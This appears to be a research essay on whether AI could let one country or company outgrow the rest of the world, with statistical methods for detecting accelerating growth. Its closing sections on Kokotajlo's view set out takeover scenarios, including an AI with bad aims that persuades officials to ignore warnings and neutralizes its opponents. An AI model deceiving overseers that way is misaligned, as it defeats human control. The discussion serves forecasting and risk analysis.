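A leading country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others, because the others trade with each other. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share past half, and cites Britain, whose share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900.

A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, so he applies the factor to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of about 72%. The same calculation for China, which has about a fifth of world output, gives two thirds. However, Britain's rise took four centuries and is evidence only that a large shift has happened before. An alliance would need a much smaller shift, because by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already have slightly more than half of world output.

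No country makes everything it needs, though. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that the United States could not quickly replace. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the damage. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share and recover within a few years or even weeks, depending on how fast it was growing. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

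This reply assumes that every country loses the same fraction of its output. The other countries could still trade among themselves, so they might lose less. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of it and the others lost one third of theirs, the leader's share would fall to 43%, below the half it needs.

### Can the others copy fast enough?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. A leader has to invent new technology, while the countries behind it can copy. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. AI technology may be just as hard to contain, because buyers can take robots and chips apart, and even announcing a result can help rivals. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce by publishing a graph of how its performance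 improved with more computation.

Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to sell its technology abroad. AI that can do intellectual work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American AI company might earn more by helping German factories build robots than by refusing, and the robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop such sales. He can imagine a small group that had seized power doing this, or an American-led alliance extending its controls on chip exports.

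Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, replied that diffusion happens at human speed. If AI makes one country's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere will still need months or years to take a new product apart and work out how to make it. By then it will be obsolete. At that pace, a six-month lead equals 50 years of normal progress. Leaks would also become rarer as AI systems replaced the people who know the secrets.

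Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with more clues. The two then realized they were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo assumed that the followers would have no comparable AI during the critical months, whereas Davidson expected them to buy it from the leader or develop their own. Davidson granted that if AI improved as quickly as in *AI 2027*, followers with AI six months out of date might well be too slow. So they disagree largely about how long the leader could keep the best AI to itself.

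Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even gradual AI progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that nobody can resist. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he argues that nobody gained one during the Industrial Revolution because imitators had decades to copy ideas from across a whole economy. An AI company, he says, could keep its ideas in one place for the few years that mattered. He adds that a company that keeps its innovations secret instead of selling them earns less and may fall behind rivals that sell theirs.

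### The precedent of leaving others behind

Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson thinks a bloc could still hold together if its members shared an ideology such as democracy, or used AI to make binding promises to each other. A single country is less likely to split, because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. That depends on the government staying stronger than the companies and people it governs, which is less certain if their shares of power are also changing quickly.

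### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson considers a company that gains a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. The company would control nearly all intellectual work. It would still need more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital, which he values at about $400 trillion in total.

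The company couldn't buy that much, so it would have to build capital that reproduces itself. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. The capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings of $1 trillion make $512 trillion. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI reaches human level, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that the race should start after a burst of software progress, when AI would be more capable, which made success seem more plausible to him. He still thinks it unlikely, partly because the government would have strong reasons to intervene.

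Refusing sales that would help rivals is easier for a company than for a country, so diffusion is less of a problem for a company. The example doesn't require superexponential growth, since capital that doubles every month grows exponentially. The company would win because its capital would grow far faster than everyone else's.

### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, models whether an early lead in AI fades or feeds on itself. The model has a leading bloc and a following one. In its simplest version, which has plenty of hardware and fast-moving investment, it tracks two gaps between them, each measured as the logarithm of a ratio. One gap, *x*, is in the quality of AI technology, and the other, *z*, is in how widely each bloc uses AI. Once any temporary head start has ended, the gaps change as follows:

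dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λ means that the follower would close that gap if nothing else affected it. The constant β measures how much a bloc improves its technology by using it, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The lead fades if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is larger than βρ.

Suppose both λs are −0.2, so either gap on its own would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, less than the product of the λs (0.04), and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows. In that case, if the gaps in quality and use start out equal and the leader starts with 1.5 times the follower's income, it has 3 times the follower's income after ten years, 20 times after twenty and about 3,400 times after thirty.

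The ratio of incomes in this example follows Ord's A log A growth, so it never becomes infinite. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the ratio could instead settle at a large value.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader's use of AI, but it can also protect the lead. The leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use of AI. Wider use improves the technology and raises income again. A lead can also grow through an intelligence explosion, which the model represents with a positive λₓ.

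Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, varying these constants and the head start. The lead faded in 20 to 24% of runs, and the leader reached 100 times the follower's income within twenty years in 39 to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often leads faded. Of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 96% involved an intelligence explosion.

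These percentages shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion. The top of the range comes from rough assumptions about how much of a software speed-up the leader could keep to itself. The ranges for β and ρ, both from 0 to 1, aren't based on any data. The model does establish that a lead can reinforce itself without an intelligence explosion, and under what conditions.

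What the follower can do about the growing lead depends heavily on its cause. Sytsma tested a policy of slowing the leader's research and its access to hardware, starting when the leader had five times the follower's income. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12% of those with one. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

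The article also warns that the model tracks income, not military or geopolitical power. The difference is large for states with nuclear weapons. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't dictate to Russia, because Russia could inflict unacceptable damage in return.

### Whose size sets the growth rate?

Davidson argues from superexponential growth to diverging shares, but neither implies the other. The growth rate of the ratio between two actors is the difference between their growth rates. Anything that raises both rates by the same amount, such as better chips that everyone can buy, cancels out. The table compares five cases, each with actors that start at sizes 2 and 1.

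| How the actors grow | Kind of growth | Sizes after three years | Ratio | Larger actor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both triple every year | Exponential | 54 and 27 | 2 | 67% |
| Both grow 3-fold, then 5-fold, then 8-fold | Superexponential | 240 and 120 | 2 | 67% |
| The larger triples every year, the smaller doubles | Exponential | 54 and 8 | 6.75 | 87% |
| Each grows at 0.1 times its own size | Superexponential | 5 and 1.4 | 3.5 | 78% |
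| Each grows at 0.1 times their combined size | Superexponential | 20 and 10 | 2 | 67% |

In the last case, growth is hyperbolic and would become infinite after three years and four months, but the ratio between the actors stays constant. Two countries that trade freely and share all their technology would be in roughly this position. In the second-to-last case, the actors grow more slowly, but the larger one pulls away because each actor's growth depends on its own size.

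Real actors are probably somewhere between these two cases. Suppose each one's growth rate is *k* times its own size plus a fraction *d* of its rival's, where *d* stands for how much it gains from the rival through trade and copying. For actors of size A and B, the ratio A/B then grows at a rate of

k(1 − d)(A − B)

This is Davidson's simplest case when *d* is 0, and when *d* is 1 the ratio stays fixed however fast both actors grow. The dispute over trade and diffusion is mostly about the size of *d*. Kokotajlo in effect replies that *d* will be close to 0 in the months that matter.

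Superexponential growth therefore concentrates power by itself only if an actor's growth rate rises with its own size, and by more than that size raises its rivals' growth rates. Forecasters can look for this by comparing actors of different sizes over the same period, which removes any acceleration they have in common. If larger actors consistently grow faster, their leads may be helping them do so. If smaller actors grow faster, shares will become more equal for as long as that lasts, even if everyone's growth is accelerating.

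The two best-known AI companies don't fit Davidson's pattern so far. OpenAI was the larger in 2025, but its revenue grew by around 200 to 300%, while Anthropic's grew by around 800%, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two companies in one year are too few to establish a rule, and some of Anthropic's growth was catch-up. But growth in their combined revenue is not evidence that the larger company's share was increasing.

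## Testing a short series for a rising growth rate

Measurements of an AI actor's power form short, noisy series, so a few points that bend upward on a logarithmic plot may reflect real acceleration or only measurement error. Climate scientists and epidemiologists have faced this problem for longer than AI forecasters, and most of the methods for handling it come from statistics those fields already use.

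### Adding a squared term

The simplest test uses the logarithm of each measurement. Under exponential growth, the logarithms lie on a straight line apart from errors, so the tester checks whether a curve fits better than a line:

log A = a + bt + ct² + error

The growth rate is the slope of this curve, b + 2ct. It is constant if c is zero and rises by 2c a year if c is positive. The logarithms for the rising path in the first section's table are 0, 1.10, 2.71 and 4.79. The curve 0.85t + 0.25t² passes within 0.02 of all four, so the growth rate rises by about 0.5 a year.

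Noise alone will make the estimate of c differ a little from zero, so the tester divides the estimate by its standard error, the typical size of the error that noise causes. By convention, a ratio above 1.96 is significant, because noise alone produces a ratio that far from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) applies the same test to global warming, but without the logarithm, because the question is whether a straight line on an ordinary plot has started to bend. With a squared term, the rate rises by the same amount every year. The paper also tries the term t log t, whose rate rises more and more slowly. With their straight-line parts removed, the two terms had a correlation of 0.97 over 56 years of data, so the test can detect a bend but can't show much about its shape.

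### What a two-year record can detect

The standard error depends mostly on how long the record is. Take n measurements spread evenly over T years, with independent errors whose standard deviation in the logarithm is s. (If s is 0.2, a typical error is about 20%.) Let t run from −T/2 to T/2. The average of t² over the window is T²/12, and the constant term in the formula can absorb that average, so only the variation of t² around it carries information about c. The sum of (t² − T²/12)² over the n points is about nT⁴/180. The standard error of c is s divided by the square root of this sum, which is 13.4s/(T²√n). Since the growth rate changes by 2cT from one end of the window to the other, the standard error of that change is

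26.8s/(T√n)

With twelve measurements over two years and errors of 20%, the standard error of the change in growth rate is 0.77 a year, so a change has to be about 1.5 to be significant. If a company's revenue is tripling every year at the start of the window, its growth rate is 1.10, so by the end it would have to be growing nearly 14-fold a year. Even then the test would miss the acceleration half the time, because errors are as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. For the test to detect the acceleration four times in five, growth would have to reach about 26-fold a year.

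The test is just as weak at detecting slowdowns. If growth slowed steadily from tripling to a halt over the two years, the growth rate would fall by 1.10, which is less than one and a half standard errors. Finding "no significant acceleration" over two years is therefore almost no evidence that growth is steady.

| Measurements | Standard error of the change in growth rate | Smallest significant rise from 3-fold yearly growth |
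|---|---|---|
| 12 over 2 years | 0.77 | To 14-fold |
| 24 over 2 years | 0.55 | To 9-fold |
| 12 over 4 years | 0.39 | To 6-fold |
| 24 over 4 years | 0.27 | To 5-fold |
| 48 over 8 years | 0.10 | To 3.6-fold |

A longer window also gives the growth rate more time to change. If the rate rises by 0.5 a year, it changes by 1.0 over two years, or 1.3 standard errors. Over four years of measurements at the same frequency, it changes by 2.0, or 7.3 standard errors. But the quantity being measured grows more than 1,000-fold in the four years it takes to detect the acceleration this clearly.

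The formula also assumes that each error is independent of the one before. But a company may use a generous definition of revenue for several quarters in a row, or a test may favour one generation of models. Errors that drift slowly look much like a bend in the trend. If each error carries over half of the previous one, the standard error for twelve measurements over two years rises by about a quarter, to 0.97, and growth would have to go from 3-fold to 20-fold for the change to be significant. In a long series with the same carry-over, the increase in the standard error approaches 73%. Measuring more often also helps less than the table suggests, because measurements taken close together share more of their errors.

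Correlated errors have changed conclusions about the climate. In *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026), each year's temperature error carries over about 53% of the previous year's. An apparent surge in warming is no longer significant once the model accounts for this correlation, and it would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. Vera-Valdés raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6 for the same reason. Even so, acceleration is significant in all five major temperature records up to 2025, after adjustments for El Niño and the sun. The two results are compatible because one comes from a test for a sudden change and the other from a test for a gradual bend over a longer record.

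### Estimating the exponent

The equation dA/dt = kA^r suggests a different test, which is to estimate r and see whether it exceeds 1. Dividing both sides by A and taking logarithms gives

log(growth rate) = log k + (r − 1) log A

The slope of a plot of the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of size is therefore r − 1. In its three years, the rising path has growth rates of 1.10, 1.61 and 2.08 at mid-year sizes of about 1.7, 6.7 and 42. The slope through these points is about 0.2, so r is about 1.2. With this value, the formula for t* gives a singularity about two years after the last measurement. But the slope falls from 0.28 between the first two points to 0.14 between the last two, whereas under hyperbolic growth it would stay the same. If the growth rate instead keeps rising by 0.5 a year, there is no singularity.

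Growth rates from neighbouring measurements are a poor basis for this estimate, because one measurement that is too high raises the growth rate before it and lowers the one after it. Epidemiologists usually fit the whole curve instead. They call the equation the generalised-growth model and write it as dC/dt = rC^p, where C is the total number of cases so far. Their exponent p is the one this report calls r, and their r is a separate constant. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) estimates both constants together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and reported new cases.

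Epidemics grow exponentially less often than textbooks assume. Chowell and Viboud list exponents above 0.85 for the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco and about 0.5 for HIV/AIDS in Japan. The exponents for Ebola ranged from near 0.1 to near 1 across districts of West Africa.

Even a small departure of the exponent from 1 can change a forecast substantially. In one set of simulated outbreaks, Chowell and Viboud set the exponent at 0.96 and *k* at 0.4 per day. Without random variation, one case grows to about 217 cases after 15 days and 18,000 after 30. An exponential curve drawn through the first case and the day 15 total would predict 47,000 cases on day 30, which is 2.6 times the simulated total. If the exponent were slightly above 1, an exponential forecast would likewise be too low.

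*GrowthPredict*, a toolbox epidemiologists use to fit these models, restricts the exponent to between 0 and 1. Anyone who uses it for AI has to change that setting, because otherwise even a perfect hyperbola would come out as exponential.

### Testing for "jolts"

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a test designed for AI. It defines a jolt as a positive third derivative of capability, meaning that capability is rising, the rise is accelerating, and the acceleration is increasing. It calls this superexponential growth.

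Plain exponential growth also passes the test, because the third derivative of e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), which is always positive. So does t³, whose third derivative is 6, although its growth rate, 3/t, falls over time. Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt isn't enough to make doubling times shrink. His paper also gives a dimensionless version, the third derivative times capability, divided by the product of the first two derivatives. This ratio is 1 for any exponential, 1/3 for t³ and more than 1 for a hyperbola, so checking whether it exceeds 1 would be a better test of whether the growth rate is rising.

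Third derivatives are also very sensitive to noise. Estimating one takes at least four measurements. The estimate is the fourth measurement, minus three times the third, plus three times the second, minus the first, and it has about 4.5 times the noise of a single measurement.

Orban tested his detector only on simulated data. At low noise it found 95% of the true jolts, with false alarms in 5% of cases. At high noise it found 85%, with false alarms in 15% of cases. The detector can therefore recognize the kind of curve he built into the simulations, but these tests provide no evidence that real AI capabilities are jolting. Orban says that such evidence requires suitable long-run data, which is not yet available.

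### Scoring rival curves

Rejecting a straight line doesn't show what should replace it. Vera-Valdés proves that, given enough data, a test for a sudden break will falsely find one in a curve that bends smoothly. Forecasters therefore often fit several curves and compare their scores.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) rewards a close fit and charges for complexity:

BIC = (number of parameters) × log(number of measurements) − 2 × log(likelihood)

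The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the fitted curve, and a lower BIC is better. With twelve measurements, each extra parameter adds 2.48 points to BIC. A squared term therefore lowers BIC only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by at least 19%, and a breakpoint, which adds both a date and a new slope, has to cut it by at least 34%. These thresholds are fairly lenient. If growth were exactly exponential with random errors, adding the squared term would still lower BIC in nearly one series out of five, and half of those would bend upward.

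Cross-validation compares curves by how well they predict data they were not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and measures how far each one misses the results of the following six months. It then adds the next data point to the early part and repeats the process. Extra parameters that fit noise in the early data usually make the predictions worse, so the method needs no separate penalty for them. However, the test periods overlap, so a single burst of progress falls into many of them and can decide the ranking. Epoch AI partly guards against this by checking whether dropping individual data points changes which curve ranks first.

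A leave-one-out score measures how well a curve predicts each observation when fitted to all the others, including later ones. It therefore rewards curves that fill gaps well, which is much easier than forecasting. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's time horizons, compares four curve shapes this way and finds that their scores are nearly the same but their forecasts differ greatly. On average, the exponential curve reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 and the quadratic one in December 2029, while the S-shaped one almost never reaches it.

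### Start dates, records and revisions

None of these methods corrects for how people collect and select data, which can change the shape of a trend.

The simplest way to change the apparent trend is to change the start date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) uses BIC to compare a single exponential with two joined at a breakpoint. It finds a break at the end of 2023, when growth fell from 13.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Someone who picks the start date after seeing the figures can therefore show either a sharp slowdown or steady growth.

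A starting date can mislead even when nobody chose it to support a conclusion. Satellite measurements showed sea level rising more slowly in their second decade than in their first, although a warming ocean should make the rise speed up. Fasullo, Nerem and Hamlington (2016), in *Is the detection of accelerated sea level rise imminent?*, attribute this largely to the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the oceans. As the oceans recovered during the 1990s, sea level rose unusually fast in the early part of the record.

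Choosing a breakpoint after looking at the data causes false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability score, searches by computer for the best breakpoint and raises an alarm if progress after it is fast enough relative to progress before. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a true doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method never missed one, only 23% of its alarms would be correct. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

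Checking the same series repeatedly has a similar effect. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Vera-Valdés tests 432 overlapping periods, each a month longer than the last, and raises the threshold so that the whole set has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With this correction, acceleration becomes detectable between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in three of the temperature records and is not yet detectable in the other two.

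Many AI series include only records, meaning models that beat every earlier one, so that researchers don't have to track every model. But a record is partly luck, and the top score tends to include more luck when more models are released. If errors are 20% and one company releases a model each quarter, the average error is zero. If ten equally good companies each release one, the model with the highest score will seem about 36% better than it is. Progress will therefore appear to speed up for a while as more companies join the industry. Record-only series are also slow to show a halt, because a period without a new record adds no data points. Epoch AI worries that frequent releases can look like faster progress, and it repeats its analysis with daily values interpolated between records.

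Revisions affect the estimate most when they change the end of a series. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that one correction could shorten the newest models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. In the example of twelve measurements over two years, cutting only the last one by 30% lowers the estimated rise in the growth rate by 0.7, almost one standard error. The 1.4-fold discrepancy between press reports of OpenAI's revenue would shift the estimate by about as much.

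### Steady parts, accelerating total

A total can have a rising growth rate even when none of its parts does, as in the earlier example of 90 units growing 3% a year and 10 units tripling every year. An exact formula gives how fast the total's growth rate rises.

Let the total A be the sum of parts A₁, A₂ and so on, each growing at its own constant rate gᵢ. If sᵢ is a part's share of the total, the growth rate of the total is the share-weighted average

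g = Σ sᵢgᵢ

A part's share grows at the difference between its own rate and the total's, so dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(gᵢ − g). The gᵢ are constant, so differentiating g gives

dg/dt = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − g)gᵢ = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − g)²

The last step subtracts g times Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − g), which changes nothing because that sum is zero. The result is the share-weighted variance of the parts' growth rates. A variance can't be negative, so the total's growth rate rises unless all the parts grow equally fast.

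In the example, the two parts have continuous growth rates of 0.03 and 1.10 and start with 90% and 10% of the total. The total's growth rate starts at 0.14 and initially rises by 0.10 a year. It rises fastest, by 0.29 a year, when the shares are equal, then more slowly as the fast-growing part becomes most of the total. It can never exceed the faster part's rate of 1.10.

*Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity*, a set of teaching notes, credits the identity to the demographer Nathan Keyfitz. Biologists know a version of it as Fisher's fundamental theorem. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) explains that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness if each type's fitness stays constant.

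If the parts' own growth rates are changing, the change in the total's growth rate is the variance plus the average of those changes. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas Romo, 2002) uses this to explain why the world population's growth rate was rising around 1979 while the average country's was falling. The average country's rate was falling by 0.46 per 10,000 a year, but the variance between countries added 0.79, so the world's rate rose by 0.33.

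The same thing can happen to the combined revenue of AI companies if a smaller one grows faster than a larger one. Forecasters can check for this by testing each company separately, or by averaging the companies' growth rates with fixed weights, which removes the variance term.

A total can also appear to grow exponentially when each of its parts grows more slowly. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2015 seemed to grow exponentially at first, but *Mathematical epidemiology* describes it as a combination of local outbreaks that started at different times, each growing more slowly than an exponential.

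### A century of information technology

The formula for the standard error suggests that a century of data could show whether the growth rate is rising, even though two years of data can't. With 50 measurements over 100 years, even errors of 0.5 in the logarithm would give a standard error of only 0.019 a year.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used series of about this length in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They studied data storage, data transmission and computing speed, each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, and all six contain only record-setting values. They fitted the same family of curves as dA/dt = kA^r, with shape parameter λ = 1 − r, and allowed errors close together in time to be correlated. In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so r was above 1 and doubling times were shrinking.

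Even these records weren't enough to identify the kind of acceleration. Nagy and colleagues compared the hyperbola with two exponentials joined at a breakpoint and with a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. The joined exponentials had a better BIC than the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to rank the curves with confidence. The estimated dates of the hyperbolas' singularities were too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and colleagues distrust the breakpoint curve for forecasting because nothing in the model rules out another change in the trend.

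The growth rate in this series may rise because the series tracks the record for computing speed, which passes from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. If each technology improves at a constant rate, its speed is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and the record follows whichever line is highest. A new technology can overtake the old one only if its line is steeper, so the record gets steeper each time this happens. The record could therefore grow superexponentially for a century even if no single technology's growth rate rose.

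*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews a large body of evidence that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long term, and adds that short stretches of these noisy trends can look like S-curves. AI forecasters therefore have to decide whether AI resembles a single technology or a succession of them.

### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

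In the simplest model of a ceiling, introduced with Ord's four phases, the growth rate falls very little at first. It drops by less than 1% as the S-curve climbs tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% of its ceiling. For a quantity that triples every year, this climb takes about two years and the growth rate falls by 0.01, far smaller than the standard error of 0.77 in the two-year example. The early data also provide almost no information about how high the ceiling is, since the growth rate at 1% of the ceiling is only about 1% lower than at 0.01%.

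In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the same data. The S-curve's squared errors were less than a tenth as large as the line's, but Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizons themselves, where a few recent models with long horizons affect the total far more than all the early ones. They acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 719 minutes has since far exceeded that level, but a new S-curve with a higher ceiling could still fit the longer record.

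Ge and colleagues concede that data alone can't rule out either possibility, so they argue from mechanism. They think AI models' basic abilities were levelling off when companies began training them to reason step by step, and that this training brought a second wave of progress that will level off too. In their model, capability is the product of several S-curves that start at different times. It grows almost exponentially as long as new curves keep starting, so a forecast of continued exponential growth assumes further breakthroughs.

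METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by contrast, describes an argument that the time horizon must eventually grow superexponentially, because an AI system that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. METR considers this a good argument but says there is little data on how sharply the curve will bend.

Even when the possible mechanisms are known, it may be impossible to tell from the curve which one produced it. For example, a technology's cost might fall by a constant percentage each year (Moore's law) or with each doubling of total production (Wright's law). Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that the two laws predict costs almost equally well, because production has usually grown exponentially. Their predictions would diverge if production's growth rate rose, because only Wright's law predicts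 that costs would then fall faster.

When several curves fit the data about equally well, people's conclusions depend largely on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a series is twice as likely under superexponential growth as under exponential growth. Someone who gave superexponential growth a 20% chance before seeing the series should now give it 33%, and someone who started at 80% should move to 89%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point: "Your priors rule here." When that reanalysis fitted a curve with a singularity to the time horizons, the estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from the one assumed at the start.

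## Economic output

Economic output has the longest record of any candidate measure of power. Statistical offices publish it every quarter, and researchers have estimated it back to the Stone Age. The standard measure is gross domestic product (GDP), which Econlib's *Did Taylor Swift Juice the Economy?* defines as the total production of final goods at market prices. Many forecasters expect faster growth in world GDP to be the clearest sign that AI is transforming the world, because almost anything AI does on a large scale should let somebody produce more.

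### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that anyone can check against GDP figures. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval (about 19% growth a year) before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (100% growth). Christiano expected slow takeoff because AI that can double output in a year should come after weaker AI that raises growth to, say, 50%, probably with years between them.

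Because the definition depends on which doubling comes first, it classifies growth by how abruptly it accelerates and doesn't separate exponential from superexponential growth. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, a one-year doubling straight after a four-year doubling corresponds to r = 3. Hyperbolic growth with any r up to 3 therefore counts as slow takeoff, even though its formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A one-off speed-up from 3% a year to 150% a year would count as fast, although growth is exponential both before and after it.

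Abrupt acceleration in this sense has been rare. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having already doubled over a period four times as long. It found one such doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a slow takeoff by Christiano's standard.

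*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI could fail the test even if it develops gradually, because it starts as a small part of the economy. You and Bye's calculation from the first section implies that AI revenue was about a seven-hundredth of world output in 2026. The table shows how fast total output would grow if the AI part tripled or grew fivefold every year, assuming that all of this revenue counts as output and that the rest of the economy grows 3% a year.

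| Year | World growth if AI triples yearly | World growth if AI grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 15% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 57% |
| 5 | 21% | 175% |
| 6 | 47% | 315% |
| 7 | 93% | 379% |

If AI output triples each year, takeoff just meets Christiano's definition of slow. If it grows fivefold each year, takeoff is fast, because total output rises by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. The dividing line is an AI growth factor of about 3.2 a year, and AI's initial size barely affects it. As in the earlier example of mixed resources, growth accelerates only because the fast-growing part makes up a rising share of the total. At either growth rate, the first two years of data would be hard to tell from an ordinary boom.

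### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

A clear acceleration in output might also come too late to be useful. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI capability would cause both the point of no return and the acceleration of output. But the two may require different capabilities, and each follows them with its own delay. He compares using growth to predict AI to using the trend in global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

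He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come before AI speeds up the whole economy. AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to have that effect, whereas a political faction could afford a single brilliant system that costs a million dollars a day. New products need factories, testing and customers, which take years, but power can change hands quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with bad aims might only have to persuade officials to ignore the small group of researchers warning about it. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so it could change the balance of power while adding little to output.

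Kokotajlo accepts that output could instead accelerate at the same time as the point of no return, or years before it. He concludes that the two are too loosely connected for growth figures to be used to estimate when the point of no return will come.

His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Non-Europeans who waited for world output to accelerate before worrying about European power would have been too late.

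The example is weaker if world output is the wrong measure. Britain's population was growing at about 0.14% a year, which doubles it in 500 years. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold over the 6,000 years before AD 1000, but common estimates are nearer 50-fold. Growth in the conquering countries was therefore already unusually fast by 1700. Kokotajlo conceded in discussion that the example supported his argument less than he had thought, and that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world GDP. The same reasoning supports measuring each AI actor separately.

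### Two ways for the measure to fail

Kokotajlo would define slow takeoff by the conditions that give people a chance to respond: smaller failures to learn from, several different AI systems and projects, and widespread concern before the point of no return. He describes two scenarios in which takeoff is slow by either his definition or Christiano's, but not both.

In the first scenario, companies need several years to spread a new technology through the economy. Weaker AI is already very profitable, the public is alarmed, many projects compete, and there have been plenty of warnings. Takeoff is therefore slow in the sense he cares about. But a dangerous system needs much less time to neutralize its opponents than robots and self-driving cars need to reach customers, so the point of no return passes while GDP still looks normal. By the time the older inventions are in wide use, research is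 far ahead of them, and annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between.

In the second scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and works with a leading company to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it soon persuades officials that its safeguards are adequate. The point of no return passes quickly, with few warnings. But the system is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Under Christiano's definition, this would count as a slow takeoff.

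One argument for using GDP is that it has a definite value, whereas nobody can measure a point of no return. Kokotajlo would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one. Another argument is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some of the useful ones should show up in GDP before a catastrophe. He answers that GDP growth might not accelerate noticeably until AI automates something like 30% of human tasks, and a system that capable could probably also do at least one of the dangerous things.

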